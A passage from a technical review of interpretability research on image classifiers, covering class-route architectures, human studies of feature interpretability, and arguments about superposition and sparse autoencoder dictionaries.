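| Avranas and Kountouris | CIFAR-10 | 93.7% | 94.4% |
| | CIFAR-100 | 76.9% | 78.8% |
| | ImageNet | 79.5% | 80.2% |
| Guo and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 95.2% | 95.1% |
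| | CIFAR-100 | 75.5% | 72.4% |
| | Tiny ImageNet | 61.9% | 55.5% |
| Norrenbrock and colleagues | Bird species | 86.6% | 85.3% |
| | Car models | 92.1% | 91.9% |
| | ImageNet | 76.1% | 75.3% |

Guo and colleagues' design loses more accuracy as the number of classes grows, while the other two stay close to or above the ordinary network's accuracy even with 1,000 classes. This is probably because Guo and colleagues' design encourages each filter to serve a single class, whereas the others let classes share features in different combinations. Many such combinations are possible. There are more than 10 million ways to choose 8 branches out of 32, as in the last blocks of Avranas and Kountouris's ImageNet network, and about 2 million ways to choose 5 features out of 50. This explanation would also fit Leavitt and Morcos's finding that rewarding units for preferring one class lowers accuracy.

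Avranas and Kountouris's gains may be partly due to switching off random branches during training, which they didn't do in the ordinary network. Their other experiments show that sharing matters most in the lower layers. The early blocks use every branch for every class, and the routes narrow only later. When they reversed this order in the CIFAR-100 network, so that the narrowest routes came first, accuracy fell from 78.8% to 76.7%. Enforcing the routes more strictly, by replacing the fourth power in the penalty with a square, also reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 94.4% to 93.1%.

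These networks show that a classifier can work well with consistent class routes and, in one case, with a short list of features for each class. They don't show that ordinary training produces such routes, because the designers either add a loss term that rewards them or hold each class's set of features fixed during the last stage of training. Comparisons with ordinary networks don't settle the question either. When Avranas and Kountouris extracted single-class detectors from an ordinary ResNeXt, only 13% of the accepted pictures belonged to the class, but this was to be expected because nothing in that network's training had linked those branches to the class. Xie and colleagues searched an ordinary VGG-16 for the units that mattered and found that about a tenth of the units could preserve nearly all the answers for a class.

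High accuracy on a class is no evidence that a network has a pathway for that class. Leavitt and Morcos made a ResNet more accurate by making its units less class-specific, while Avranas and Kountouris made a ResNeXt more accurate by giving each class its own combination of branches.

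## Tests with people

Norrenbrock and colleagues compared their bird features with attributes that people had labelled, but they didn't ask anyone what the features meant. Researchers have used three kinds of test to find out whether people can understand a pathway. Some ask people to rate how meaningful a feature looks. Others show people two groupings of the same pictures and ask which is more consistent. In the most demanding tests, people predict something, such as whether a feature will fire for a new picture or which class the network will choose. Unlike a rating, a prediction can turn out to be wrong, for example if someone expects a "clearly pointed ears" feature to fire for a fox and it doesn't.

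### Preferences between groupings

Wang and colleagues clustered the pictures in each of 100 randomly chosen ImageNet classes, once by their gates and once by another measure. Four crowd workers per class then saw the top three groups from each clustering and judged which groups looked more consistent.

| Gates compared with | Preferred the gates | Preferred the other | No difference |
|---|---|---|---|
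| Activations after the last pooling step | 52% | 22% | 26% |
| Gates from the Feedback Network | 38% | 35% | 27% |

The Feedback Network, an earlier method, fits a gate to every unit at every position. In VGG-16 that means about 13 million gates, compared with about 4,000 for Wang and colleagues' method. With 400 judgements per comparison, 38% against 35% is 152 votes against 140, a gap that could easily be due to chance. There is therefore no good evidence that people find the groups from Wang and colleagues' method more consistent.

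The preference was clear, at 52% against 22%, but the comparison was uneven. The activations came from one point near the top of the network, while the gates came from all 13 convolutional layers. The gates could therefore reflect colours and layouts that the top of the network had partly discarded, which would help group pictures that look alike.

The workers also saw only pictures, not channels or paths. Their answers show that similar gates correspond to similar-looking pictures, but not that anyone could interpret the gates. Kwon and colleagues' 33 participants compared circuits, but they too gave a preference and didn't have to predict anything.

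### Ratings of single features

The largest set of ratings comes from *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model*, which also produced the Granny Smith circuit. For each layer, the researchers rated 640 visualisations of learned features and ordinary neurons without knowing which were which. They judged whether each was interpretable, scoring "yes" as 1, "maybe" as 0.5 and "no" as 0. To check for bias in their own ratings, they had 16 students with no background in the field do the same task, which took each student about two hours.

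Both groups found the learned features clearer than the neurons at every layer. Features in the middle layers were the hardest to read. Some responded to the space between two objects or to vanishing points, which are difficult to recognise and describe. This is a particular problem for pathways, because simple features should combine into parts of objects in these layers.

The ratings depended on how the researchers presented each feature. An early feature may fire in only one patch, so it is hard to interpret from a whole picture. One such feature detected L-shaped corners, but only when the corner lined up with the grid of patches, which people could see only in close-up. The displays also listed the classes associated with a feature, which may have made late features look clearer than they would have from the pictures alone.

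Pictures alone can also suggest the wrong meaning. In a survey from *FaCT* (2025), people rate 46 collections of images from 1 to 5, some with the relevant regions highlighted. In an example from the instructions, a collection seems to represent the colour black, but the highlighting covers only part of the black area, so black can't be the whole explanation.

Neither the researchers nor the students rated a complete circuit, which can be hard to understand even if each of its features is clear. The Granny Smith diagram has three features in each of 11 layers. If a reader had a 90% chance of interpreting each feature correctly, independently of the others, the chance of getting all 33 right would be 0.9³³, or about 3%. The reader would also have to understand the links between the features.

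### Predicting when a unit fires

*Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) introduced a test of whether people can predict which pictures activate a channel of InceptionV1. Participants see pictures that activate the channel very strongly and others that activate it very weakly. They then choose which of two new pictures activates it strongly. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

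In the main experiment, ten people were right 92% of the time when the examples were photographs, 82% when they were synthetic images optimised to activate the channel, and close to chance with no examples. In a second experiment, 23 people were right 73% of the time with only one photograph and 65% with only one synthetic image. Experts did no better than lay people. Hand-picked channels were not significantly easier than random ones, which is some reassurance that published examples aren't wholly unrepresentative.

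*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) repeated the test on 767 units from nine networks, with more than 1,900 crowd workers. The networks ranged from GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million weights, to one with 89 million, and some had been trained on 400 million pictures instead of about one million. People scored around 80% with photographs for every network. None of the newer networks was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet, which was then almost a decade old.

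That 80% overstates how well people understood the units, because the new pictures were the most extreme in the whole collection. In a harder version of the task, Zimmermann and colleagues tested units from two networks with less extreme pictures, starting at the 99th percentile of activation. A picture at that level still activates the unit more strongly than 99% of pictures do, yet accuracy dropped sharply, and with synthetic examples it was near chance. A pathway has to explain how the network recognises ordinary pictures of cats, most of which are probably much less extreme.

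People also got some answers right by elimination. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, replaced the strongly activating examples with pictures from the middle of the ranking, which carry almost no information about the unit. People should then have scored 50%, but they scored 60.0% for a ResNet-50 and 53.6% for a ViT, because they could still use the weakly activating examples to work out what the unit did not respond to. Zimmermann and colleagues had found the ResNet slightly easier to interpret than the ViT, but subtracting these baselines reverses the order.

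### Pointing and naming

Colin and colleagues therefore replaced the choice between two pictures with two other tasks. Participants saw a synthetic image and nine pictures that strongly activated a learned feature, with heat maps of where it fired. Some then clicked on the place in a new picture where they expected the feature to fire. Others described the feature in their own words and rated their confidence from 1 to 5.

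The score for a click depends on p, the share of the picture where the feature is weaker than at the clicked point, and on q, the same share for a point of average activation. If p is at least q, the score is

s = 0.5 + 0.5 · (p − q) / (1 − q)

and otherwise it is 0.5 · p/q. If q is 0.7, a click with p = 0.85 scores 0.75. Colin and colleagues treat 0.5 as chance, but a click at a random point would average only 0.40 in this example. The scale is thus slightly harsh on features that fire in a small area.

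The analysis covered about 13,400 responses from 377 people. The features came from the last layers of six vision transformers. Each was among the three that mattered most to the classification of at least one picture, so they are the kind that would appear at the end of a pathway. The table gives click scores out of 100, how similar different people's descriptions were, and people's average confidence.

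| Network | Click score | Agreement | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small ViT | 80.3 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| Larger ViT | 86.0 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 0.443 | 3.38 |
| DINOv2 | 71.0 | 0.433 | 3.68 |

The two ViTs learned from labelled pictures. The other four networks, general-purpose models that learned from unlabelled pictures or captions, all scored below the larger ViT, which is about the same size as they are. Networks whose features fired in small areas were the easiest to interpret. The correlation with click scores was 0.91, but this is based on only six networks.

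People were most confident about DINOv2's features, but they were worst at locating those features and agreed least about what they were. This is some reason to doubt ratings in general, because a rating of "interpretable" probably reflects much the same feeling as confidence. The finding that learned features are clearer than neurons still stands, since the raters compared the two under the same conditions, but the size of the ratings is a poor measure of how well people understood the features.

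Agreement can also be misleading. If everyone described every feature of a bird class as "bird", they would agree perfectly, but the descriptions would be useless. *ConEx* (2026) guards against this in its user study by also measuring the similarity between people's descriptions of different concepts in the same class. If a set of concepts is good, different people should describe the same concept similarly, but each concept should get a different description.

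### Predicting the classifier's answer

A person who understands how a network recognises a class should be able to predict some of its answers. *VisionLogic* (Geng, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 465 people. Participants studied pictures with the network's answers and one of several kinds of explanation, then predicted its answers for new pictures shown without explanations.

VisionLogic, the method being tested, ranks the features that enter a network's final layer by their contribution to the predicted class, then adds them one by one until they are enough to reproduce the prediction. This typically took one feature in a ResNet-50 and three in a ViT. Many more features were active than needed. In one ViT class, a feature was active in 78% of the pictures but selected in only 10%. To show what a selected feature responds to, the method blurs parts of the picture until the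 feature switches off.

The comparison included saliency maps (heat maps of the picture) and two older methods for finding visual concepts, ACE and CRAFT. The table gives the average accuracy of people's predictions over three sessions.

| Explanation | Husky or wolf | Otter or beaver | Kit fox or red fox |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.2% | 89.0% | 85.7% |
| Saliency maps | 63.0% | 88.8% | 79.7% |
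| ACE | 68.7% | 85.5% | 80.0% |
| CRAFT | 60.5% | 89.4% | 78.5% |
| VisionLogic | 85.3% | 98.1% | 83.8% |

VisionLogic was significantly better than all the alternatives in the husky and wolf task, which was about finding a bias in the network. In the otter and beaver task, Geng and colleagues report a significant advantage only over ACE and CRAFT. In the fox task, which was about understanding the network's mistakes, people did best with no explanation.

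An explanation can make people worse at predicting a network's answers. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes a similar test in which people studied five examples and then predicted the network's answers for seven new pictures. People who saw uninformative explanations were less accurate than people who saw none. A pathway that looks sensible but is unfaithful could also lower accuracy.

The husky result is the best evidence that a short list of features can help people predict what a classifier will do. But the list covers only the last layer, so the result doesn't show whether the route through earlier layers would help. The saliency maps were also a control condition, so outperforming them doesn't show that the list is better than the best heat maps.

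No study here shows that people predict a classifier's output better when given a whole pathway than when given a heat map or example images, and nobody appears to have made that comparison. It would need one group given the full pathway, one given only its last layer, one given a heat map and one given only example images. A fifth group, given a plausible but wrong pathway, would show whether any benefit came from the diagram's content or just from having a diagram.

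### Labels written by machines

Tests with people are slow. In a user study for *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026), participants took 25 minutes on average to interpret two learned features, one for leafless branches and one for water, and predict where each would fire. At that rate, the 33 features of the Granny Smith circuit would take nearly seven hours. Researchers therefore often use a program instead of a person.

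Klindt and colleagues automated the choice between two pictures. Their program measures how similar each new picture looks to the nine strongest examples and picks the closer one. They compared its choices with those of Zimmermann and colleagues' participants on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement reached up to 0.71 in the early layers of a ResNet-50 but was lower in later layers, where pictures of one class have most in common.

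Other programs write the labels, as in Kroeger and Bindschaedler's cluster paths and Ding and colleagues' circuits for icons. These labels are fluent and take little effort to produce, but a language model that sees only pictures describes what they have in common, which may not be what the network detects. For example, formal suits appear on one of the paths for grey hair, but the network may not be detecting them.

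A label can also fit one class but not another. Geng and colleagues found a ResNet feature that responded to both fox ears and church tops, perhaps because both are triangular. A language model given only the fox pictures would probably label the feature "fox ears".

*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* notes that many visual features are hard to describe in words, even when example patches make the pattern obvious. Programs that choose labels from a fixed vocabulary can miss these features, and a labeller that must always answer will name them even when no name fits.

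The program used to score labels may have weaknesses. Colin and colleagues scored how well people's descriptions fitted the pictures using CLIP, which was also one of the six networks they were studying. Six other models gave similar scores, with correlations of 0.74 to 0.94, so the choice of scoring model probably mattered little there. A stricter check is to give someone only the label and ask them to predict where the feature will fire in new pictures, including pictures of other classes. The label "fox ears" would fail this check if the feature also fired on a picture of a church.

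## Evidence against a hierarchy of discrete features

The feature that responded to both fox ears and church tops might be better named "triangular tips", but some features may have no short name. A complete, readable pathway exists only if the network's whole computation divides into separate features that people can name, each built from simpler ones in the layers below. Otherwise, even a perfect method of tracing pathways would leave out part of how the network recognises a class.

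### The strong feature hypothesis

Smith (2024), in *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong*, distinguishes two versions of the claim that networks represent features as directions. The weak version is that some or many of the features a network uses are directions, and the strong version is that all or nearly all of them are. Smith argues that much work with sparse autoencoders also assumes that each direction has a single meaning, which a person can understand without looking at the rest of the network. The strong feature hypothesis combines this assumption with the strong version. If it were true, a long enough list of features would completely describe what the network computes.

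Smith accepts the weak version because researchers have found many directions for features such as wheels or fur. But the rest of the computation could still take another form, however many of these directions they find.

Some of Smith's objections concern the idea that a feature has a single meaning. "Dog" could be one simple feature or a compound of breeds, and no fact about the world determines which. A network may also need internal quantities that correspond to nothing in the input, like the variable a computer program uses to count how many times it has repeated a step. Nobody could interpret such a quantity from the pictures that activate it most. A feature's role can also depend on where the network uses it. In a small language model, Smith found features that helped to track whether a noun was singular or plural, although the examples that activated them most suggested a narrower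 role.

Another objection is that a network can use knowledge without storing it as a feature, which the philosopher Daniel Dennett called tacit representation. Smith's example is AlphaZero, a chess program that searches through possible continuations. If a very deep search leads it to choose one move over another, the reasons may not be stored anywhere inside it. An image classifier does no such search, so the example applies only loosely. The nearest equivalent would be a cat score that sums thousands of small influences, none of which represents "ear" or "fur".

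In a later comment, Smith wrote that "is wrong" would have been a better title and relied mainly on an infinite regress argument. If a network recognises a cat by activating a cat feature, we still need to explain how that feature recognises cats. This is a serious objection to a mere list of features. A hierarchy would end the regress by explaining the cat feature in terms of simpler features, and those in terms of still simpler ones, down to sums of pixels. This works only if every step is simple enough to explain, and in the Granny Smith circuit the step from round green fruit to a particular apple was the one with a large unexplained part.

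A reader of Smith's post objected that existing methods can't distinguish a network without discrete features from one whose features people can't understand. Smith replied that a structure that has a clear function but doesn't fit the hierarchy would count as evidence against it. The difference matters less to someone who wants a readable pathway, since neither network would have one.

### One unit for cats and cars

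The best-known polysemantic unit is in InceptionV1 and responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Pathways traced through units would include it for both classes, so cats and cars would seem to share a step even if the network used the unit for unrelated features. Ablation wouldn't expose the error, because removing the unit could impair recognition of both classes, just as it would if they shared a feature.

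The usual explanation has been superposition, in which features share units because there are more features than units. The smallest example has three features and two units. Suppose that fur, wheel and leaf are directions of length 1 in a plane, 120 degrees apart:

fur = (1, 0),  wheel = (−0.5, 0.87),  leaf = (−0.5, −0.87)

The two numbers are the activations of the two units, which can be negative, as in the running total of a ViT. When several features are present, their directions add up. A later layer reads a feature by taking the dot product of the activations and that feature's direction. Each feature present at strength 1 adds 1 to its own reading and −0.5 to the readings of the other two.

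| Features present | Unit 1, unit 2 | Fur reading | Wheel reading | Leaf reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fur | 1, 0 | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Wheel | −0.5, 0.87 | −0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |
| Leaf | −0.5, −0.87 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 1 |
| Fur and wheel | 0.5, 0.87 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| Wheel and leaf | −1, 0 | −1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| All three | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If only one feature is present, a ReLU removes the negative readings and leaves the right answer. If two are present, each has only half its proper strength, and if all three are present, they cancel out, so the network can't distinguish all three from none. The arrangement therefore works only if the features rarely occur together. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) studies mathematically how many features a layer can hold when later steps have to read them linearly.

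Suppose a researcher draws a pathway through every unit whose activation is clearly different from zero. Wheel and leaf both activate units 1 and 2, so their pathways are identical (a Jaccard overlap of 1) even though they share no features. Fur activates only unit 1, and so does a picture with both a wheel and a leaf. Recording the signs of the activations would separate these cases, but there would still be no unit that represents a wheel.

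The effect of removing a unit is also hard to interpret. Setting unit 2 to zero for a picture of a wheel changes the activations to (−0.5, 0). The readings for wheel and leaf are then both 0.25, so the later layers can no longer distinguish a wheel from a leaf. Unit 2 is clearly necessary, but it carries the difference between the wheel and leaf features.

### A second reading of InceptionV1

Cammarata, one of the researchers behind *Zoom In*, now thinks that superposition was the wrong explanation for its best-known examples. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an informal essay from October 2026, Cammarata re-examines the circuit in which InceptionV1 seemed to spread a car feature over a group of dog units. The original interpretation was that later units would recover the car from this combination. Cammarata reports that no later unit does so, and knows of no other published circuit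 of this kind.

The unit for cats and cars also has a simpler explanation. According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), Cammarata contends that it responds to a V shape shared by cat faces and car fronts. If so, the unit represents a single feature, and the pathways for cats and cars share a real step. But a V shape isn't a part of a cat or a car, so it wouldn't fit a tidy hierarchy of parts and objects.

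Cammarata blames the design of InceptionV1 for its unreadable later layers. Almost none of the units in its last layer were easy to interpret, compared with 99–100% in a version with an improved design but the same size and training data. Cammarata also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Small networks had one unit for many kinds of car, and larger ones had separate units for particular kinds. If superposition were the main response to a shortage of units, the small networks should have had single units that responded to unrelated things.

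This is the best evidence so far that image classifiers can have readable units throughout, but it is weaker evidence for discrete features. Cammarata describes units that grow during training as a branch sprouts smaller branches. In a language model, a neuron that detected "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". The inputs such a unit detects are connected by its training history, but no single property is common to them all. Weak activations include more of these related inputs, and people in Zimmermann and colleagues' tests also found units much harder to predict when the pictures produced less extreme activations.

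Other researchers were cautious about the wider claim that networks are easy to understand. Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found it interesting but did not think it significantly changed the overall picture.

Theory gives a reason to expect readable units in some networks. *Complete or Sparse* (2026) proves that, under certain assumptions, the most efficient code gives each unit one feature if activations can't be negative and the network has to limit their total energy. For example, suppose two independent features are each 0 or 1 with equal probability. If each has its own unit, the sum of the squared activations averages 1. If the code is rotated by 45 degrees, one unit carries the sum of the features and the other their difference. The difference is sometimes negative, so the second unit needs a constant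 added to it, which raises the average energy to 1.5. This example has as many units as features, whereas superposition is supposed to occur when there are fewer units than features.

### How the dictionary changes the features

Researchers turned to sparse autoencoders to get around polysemantic units. An autoencoder learns a list of features, often called its dictionary. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026), citing a 2025 study by Leask and colleagues, notes that such features are not the only way to decompose a network's activations. Two dictionaries could describe the same layer well but lead to different pathways.

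One reason is the size of the dictionary. Smith imagines a network that represents coloured shapes with three colour features and three shape features. A large enough autoencoder might learn the nine combinations, such as "red circle", instead of the six features that the network uses. Training can favour this when the colour and shape directions are at right angles, every direction in the dictionary has length 1, and the training penalty is the sum of the autoencoder's activations.

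| Dictionary | Active for a red circle | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 3 colours and 3 shapes | red (1), circle (1) | 2 |
| 9 combinations | red circle (1.41) | 1.41 |

A dictionary of six features (three colours and three shapes) and a dictionary of their nine combinations both reconstruct the activations perfectly, but the second has a 29% lower sparsity penalty. The choice of dictionary also changes how much pathways overlap. A red circle and a red square use three of the six features between them and share one (a Jaccard overlap of 0.33), but they share none of the nine combinations.

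In splitting, a larger dictionary replaces a general feature with several specific ones. Smith, following Gao, points out that the uninteresting limit of this process is a separate feature for every input. Every picture would then have its own pathway. The number of features therefore affects consistency, much as the number of clusters did for Kroeger and Bindschaedler's paths.

Absorption, in which a specific feature takes over part of a general one, is more troublesome for a hierarchy. Suppose a network represents every bird with a direction b and adds a second direction c, at right angles to b, for cowbirds. An accurate dictionary would have the features "bird" and "cowbird", and both would be active for a cowbird, with a penalty of 2. The autoencoder can reduce the penalty to 1.41 by learning the combined direction (b + c)/1.41 instead of c. A cowbird then activates only this combined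 feature, and the "bird" feature stays inactive.

The dictionary would now appear to contain a bird feature that oddly excludes cowbirds. A cowbird's pathway would omit "bird", although the network represents cowbirds as birds in the same way as before. If sparrows had the features "bird" and "sparrow", the overlap between a cowbird and a sparrow would fall from 1/3 to zero. Absorption may also have made it harder for Olson and colleagues to find DINOv2 features that covered a whole WordNet group, since a feature with one absorbed class no longer covers the whole group.

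Chance also affects the dictionary, because training starts from random weights. In the example of coloured shapes, a dictionary with seven places could hold the six basic features and one combination. If all nine coloured shapes are equally common, each choice of combination gives the same error and penalty. The random seed, the number that fixes the starting weights, would then determine which combination the autoencoder learned. Smith notes that, under the strong feature hypothesis, sufficiently good autoencoders should all find the same true set of features, but knew of no evidence that they do, even in toy models.

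### Readable features in untrained networks

A dictionary can also look meaningful when the network has learned nothing. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) write in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* that sparse autoencoders, probes and even causal analyses can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis made many comparisons without correcting for chance, so it indicated that parts of the salmon's brain predicted emotional situations.

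When a dictionary has many features, a chance match between a feature and a class can easily be mistaken for a meaningful one. Comparing 12,288 features with 1,000 classes gives about 12 million pairs, so a coincidence with a probability of one in a million would occur about 12 times.

Readable features in an untrained network need not be due to chance, because random layers preserve some of the structure of their input. This is why Alain and Bengio's probes could classify digits from a network's activations before training. Two pictures of blue sky will probably have similar activations whatever the weights are, and an autoencoder could learn a "blue sky" feature from them. That feature would describe the pictures accurately, but it would not be evidence that training had built a step towards recognising anything.

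Méloux and colleagues recommend testing every explanation against explicit alternatives and stating how uncertain it is. To test a pathway, one could train the same autoencoder on a copy of the network with random weights and check whether the resulting diagrams look just as convincing. The ablation results for trained networks give some protection against being misled by convincing diagrams, because a feature whose removal lowers one class score in particular affects the network's output as well as describing the pictures.

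### Landing gear and its surroundings

These problems appear in a trained classifier of aircraft photographs. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (Sharma, 2026) examined a ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network, which sorted photographs into 70 families of aircraft with 92.2% accuracy. The network's last stage divides a picture into 49 patches with 768 activations each. Sharma trained an autoencoder with 8,192 features on these activations and studied the 50 patches that activated each feature most.

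Many of the features corresponded to recognisable parts, but none of the eight that Sharma examined in detail responded to only one part. A feature for rear landing gear also responded to engines, and one for flap track fairings (the covers of the flap mechanism under a wing) also responded to areas of the fuselage. Others combined a part with its surroundings, such as the wing with the area around the engine.

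The features didn't correspond to a set of parts shared by all aircraft. The 50 strongest patches for the landing gear feature all came from Boeing 737s. For another feature, which covered landing gear struts and nearby areas, the strongest patches all came from Dash 8s. Windows had at least two features, one for business jets and one for airliners. In the expected hierarchy, a general landing gear or window feature would contribute to many classes. The network may have discarded such general features by its last stage, or the autoencoder may have split them.

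Sharma then compared blurring the patches with removing the features. The table gives averages over the eight features, with 50 cases for each.

| Change | Fall in class score | Predictions that changed |
|---|---|---|
| Blur the feature's patch | 0.478 | 1.5% |
| Blur a random patch | 0.080 | 0.5% |
| Blur 3 × 3 patches around the feature | 4.503 | 22.0% |
| Blur 3 × 3 patches elsewhere | 1.074 | 4.5% |
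| Remove the feature from its strongest patch | 0.007 | 0% |
| Remove the feature from all 49 patches | 0.098 | 0% |

The features located important areas well, since blurring those areas did about four times as much damage as blurring others. But removing a feature everywhere had only about a fiftieth of the effect of blurring the area around it, so most of the evidence in that area must have reached the class score through other features. Sharma concludes that the classifier's evidence is spread over many features and places.

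The features also seem to extend well beyond their strongest patches. After this stage, the network averages the 49 patches, so each patch's contribution to the class score should be roughly proportional to the feature's activation there. Removing a feature everywhere had 14 times the effect of removing it from its strongest patch, so on average a feature must have been active in about 14 patches or more. That is a large area for a part such as a landing gear or a cockpit.

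Some of the apparent spread may come from the autoencoder. Its penalty averages over all 8,192 features, so 100 features with an activation of 1 in the same patch would add only about 0.0001 to the loss. A penalty this weak could leave many features active, each with a small effect. Sharma removed features only one at a time, and in Zhou and colleagues' ablations of ordinary units, removing five or ten together did far more damage to a class than removing one. Sharma's experiment is therefore good evidence that no single sparse feature is an indispensable step, but it does not show whether a small group of features could be.

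### Features with more than one dimension

The strong feature hypothesis also fails if some features can't be single directions. *Understanding AI from the Inside* lists low-dimensional manifolds (curves or surfaces in activation space) among the forms a concept can take. Researchers who analysed small networks in detail found inputs arranged in circles and lattices.

Suppose a classifier represents the angle θ at which an aeroplane's nose points in a picture. A single number from 0 to 360 would put 1 degree and 359 degrees far apart, although the pictures are almost the same. The pair (cos θ, sin θ) avoids this by placing the angles on a circle. The two numbers aren't independent features, since a cosine of 1 forces the sine to be 0, and both are generally needed to identify the angle.

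A sparse autoencoder has to cover this circle with separate directions. If only one can be active at a time, eight evenly spaced directions leave up to 15% of the squared size of the activations unexplained, and keeping the error below 1% takes 32. The dictionary would then contain 32 features such as "nose at 45 degrees", and a diagram of them would look like a set of discrete detectors even though the network has one continuous quantity.

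This would make pathways unstable. Two aeroplanes whose angles differed by 12 degrees would never activate the same feature. Turning one picture by 10 degrees would change the active feature about 89% of the time, even if the network's representation had moved only slightly and its answer hadn't changed. Something similar may explain part of the change in cluster paths when Kroeger and Bindschaedler rotated and shifted their pictures.

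A pathway could include the whole circle as one step and still be a hierarchy of features. However, a list of which features fired would no longer describe the pathway, because the position on the circle carries the information. Continuous features are therefore a stronger objection to explanations based on firing patterns than to circuits in general.

### Recovering a hierarchy by assuming one

Some failures to find a hierarchy may be due to the tools. Nguyen, Ding and Vidal (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Embedding & Pursuit for Interpretable Image Classification*, study sparse coding, which they use to describe a vision-language model's vector for an image with a few named concepts from a dictionary. Ordinary sparse coding ignores how the concepts are related, so it could describe a cat as "tabby" and "vehicle" and still lead to the right class.

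The method starts from a known hierarchy of concepts and arranges the concept vectors to match it. It assumes that the right concepts for a picture form a path down from the top, such as animal, cat, tabby. With this setup, hierarchical sparse coding reliably recovered the concepts, while ordinary sparse coding failed. On real pictures, the method also found the right concepts more often than the methods it was compared with. Its classification accuracy was competitive with theirs, and higher when there were few training pictures.

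If ordinary sparse coding fails even when the concepts form a hierarchy, its failure on a trained classifier is poor evidence that the classifier has no hierarchy. Absorption may explain these failures, because a penalty on active features discourages using both a general concept and a specific one.

However, the success of the hierarchical method doesn't show that classifiers contain such hierarchies, because people supplied the hierarchy and the method imposed it. It is also a hierarchy of kinds, with tabby under cat, whereas the expected pathway goes from parts to wholes. An ear and a tail are both parts of a cat, but neither is above the other, so they don't fit on a single path. A picture of a cat beside a truck would need two paths.

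Better dictionaries may also miss part of a network's activity. *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* examines the activity that autoencoders for language models miss. Part of this error, called nonlinear error, seems to contain few of the linear features that a larger dictionary would add, so a larger dictionary alone is unlikely to remove it. A more careful search for the active features explained more of the activations but reduced the nonlinear error only slightly. Using autoencoders from earlier parts of the network reduced it further.

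### Partial accounts that still predict interventions

An incomplete set of features can still be useful. Smith distinguishes between finding examples and giving exhaustive guarantees. The graffiti feature in the freight car circuit is one such example. Removing it changed the network's scores in the predicted direction, and that result holds whether or not the rest of the network divides into features. But a partial account can't rule out other misleading features.

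In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), Goel, Kauvar and Turner report a preliminary finding that a feature's connections to later parts of a model predict whether changing the feature will steer the model's behaviour.

Others have returned to single neurons, mostly in language models. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what a neuron adds to the model's output instead of what makes it fire. One neuron in a Llama model fired for two unrelated questions, one about a password-cracking program and one about the author of a Gospel, and added "John" both times. Neurons added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases. A neuron can look polysemantic from its inputs and still have one consistent effect, and it would be worth checking whether this also happens in image classifiers.

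Even if every neuron is readable, a pathway may contain too many neurons to be readable. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) found that a language model's neurons are sparse and that short descriptions can predict when they fire. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 language models need for each token (a word or part of one) to keep their predictions almost unchanged. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the largest still needed about twenty times as many neurons as the smallest.

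Complete accounts remain rare even for tiny networks. *AlgZoo* (Hilton, 2026) describes models with 8 to 1,408 weights that perform simple algorithmic tasks. The largest that Hilton's group more or less fully understands has 32 weights, and a substantial effort has so far failed to explain one with 432. These results show that a full explanation is a much stricter standard than a diagram of the main contributors. However, these models don't classify pictures, and a failure to understand one doesn't prove that it lacks discrete features.

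Some of the largest research groups have moved away from that goal. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which includes Smith, describes moving from ambitious reverse-engineering to more direct work on practical problems. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) says that Anthropic's team used to focus mainly on fully understanding the mechanisms of networks, but now gives more priority to research likely to help AI safety within about 18 months. One reason is the growing need to catch unwanted behaviour that a model's written reasoning doesn't reveal.
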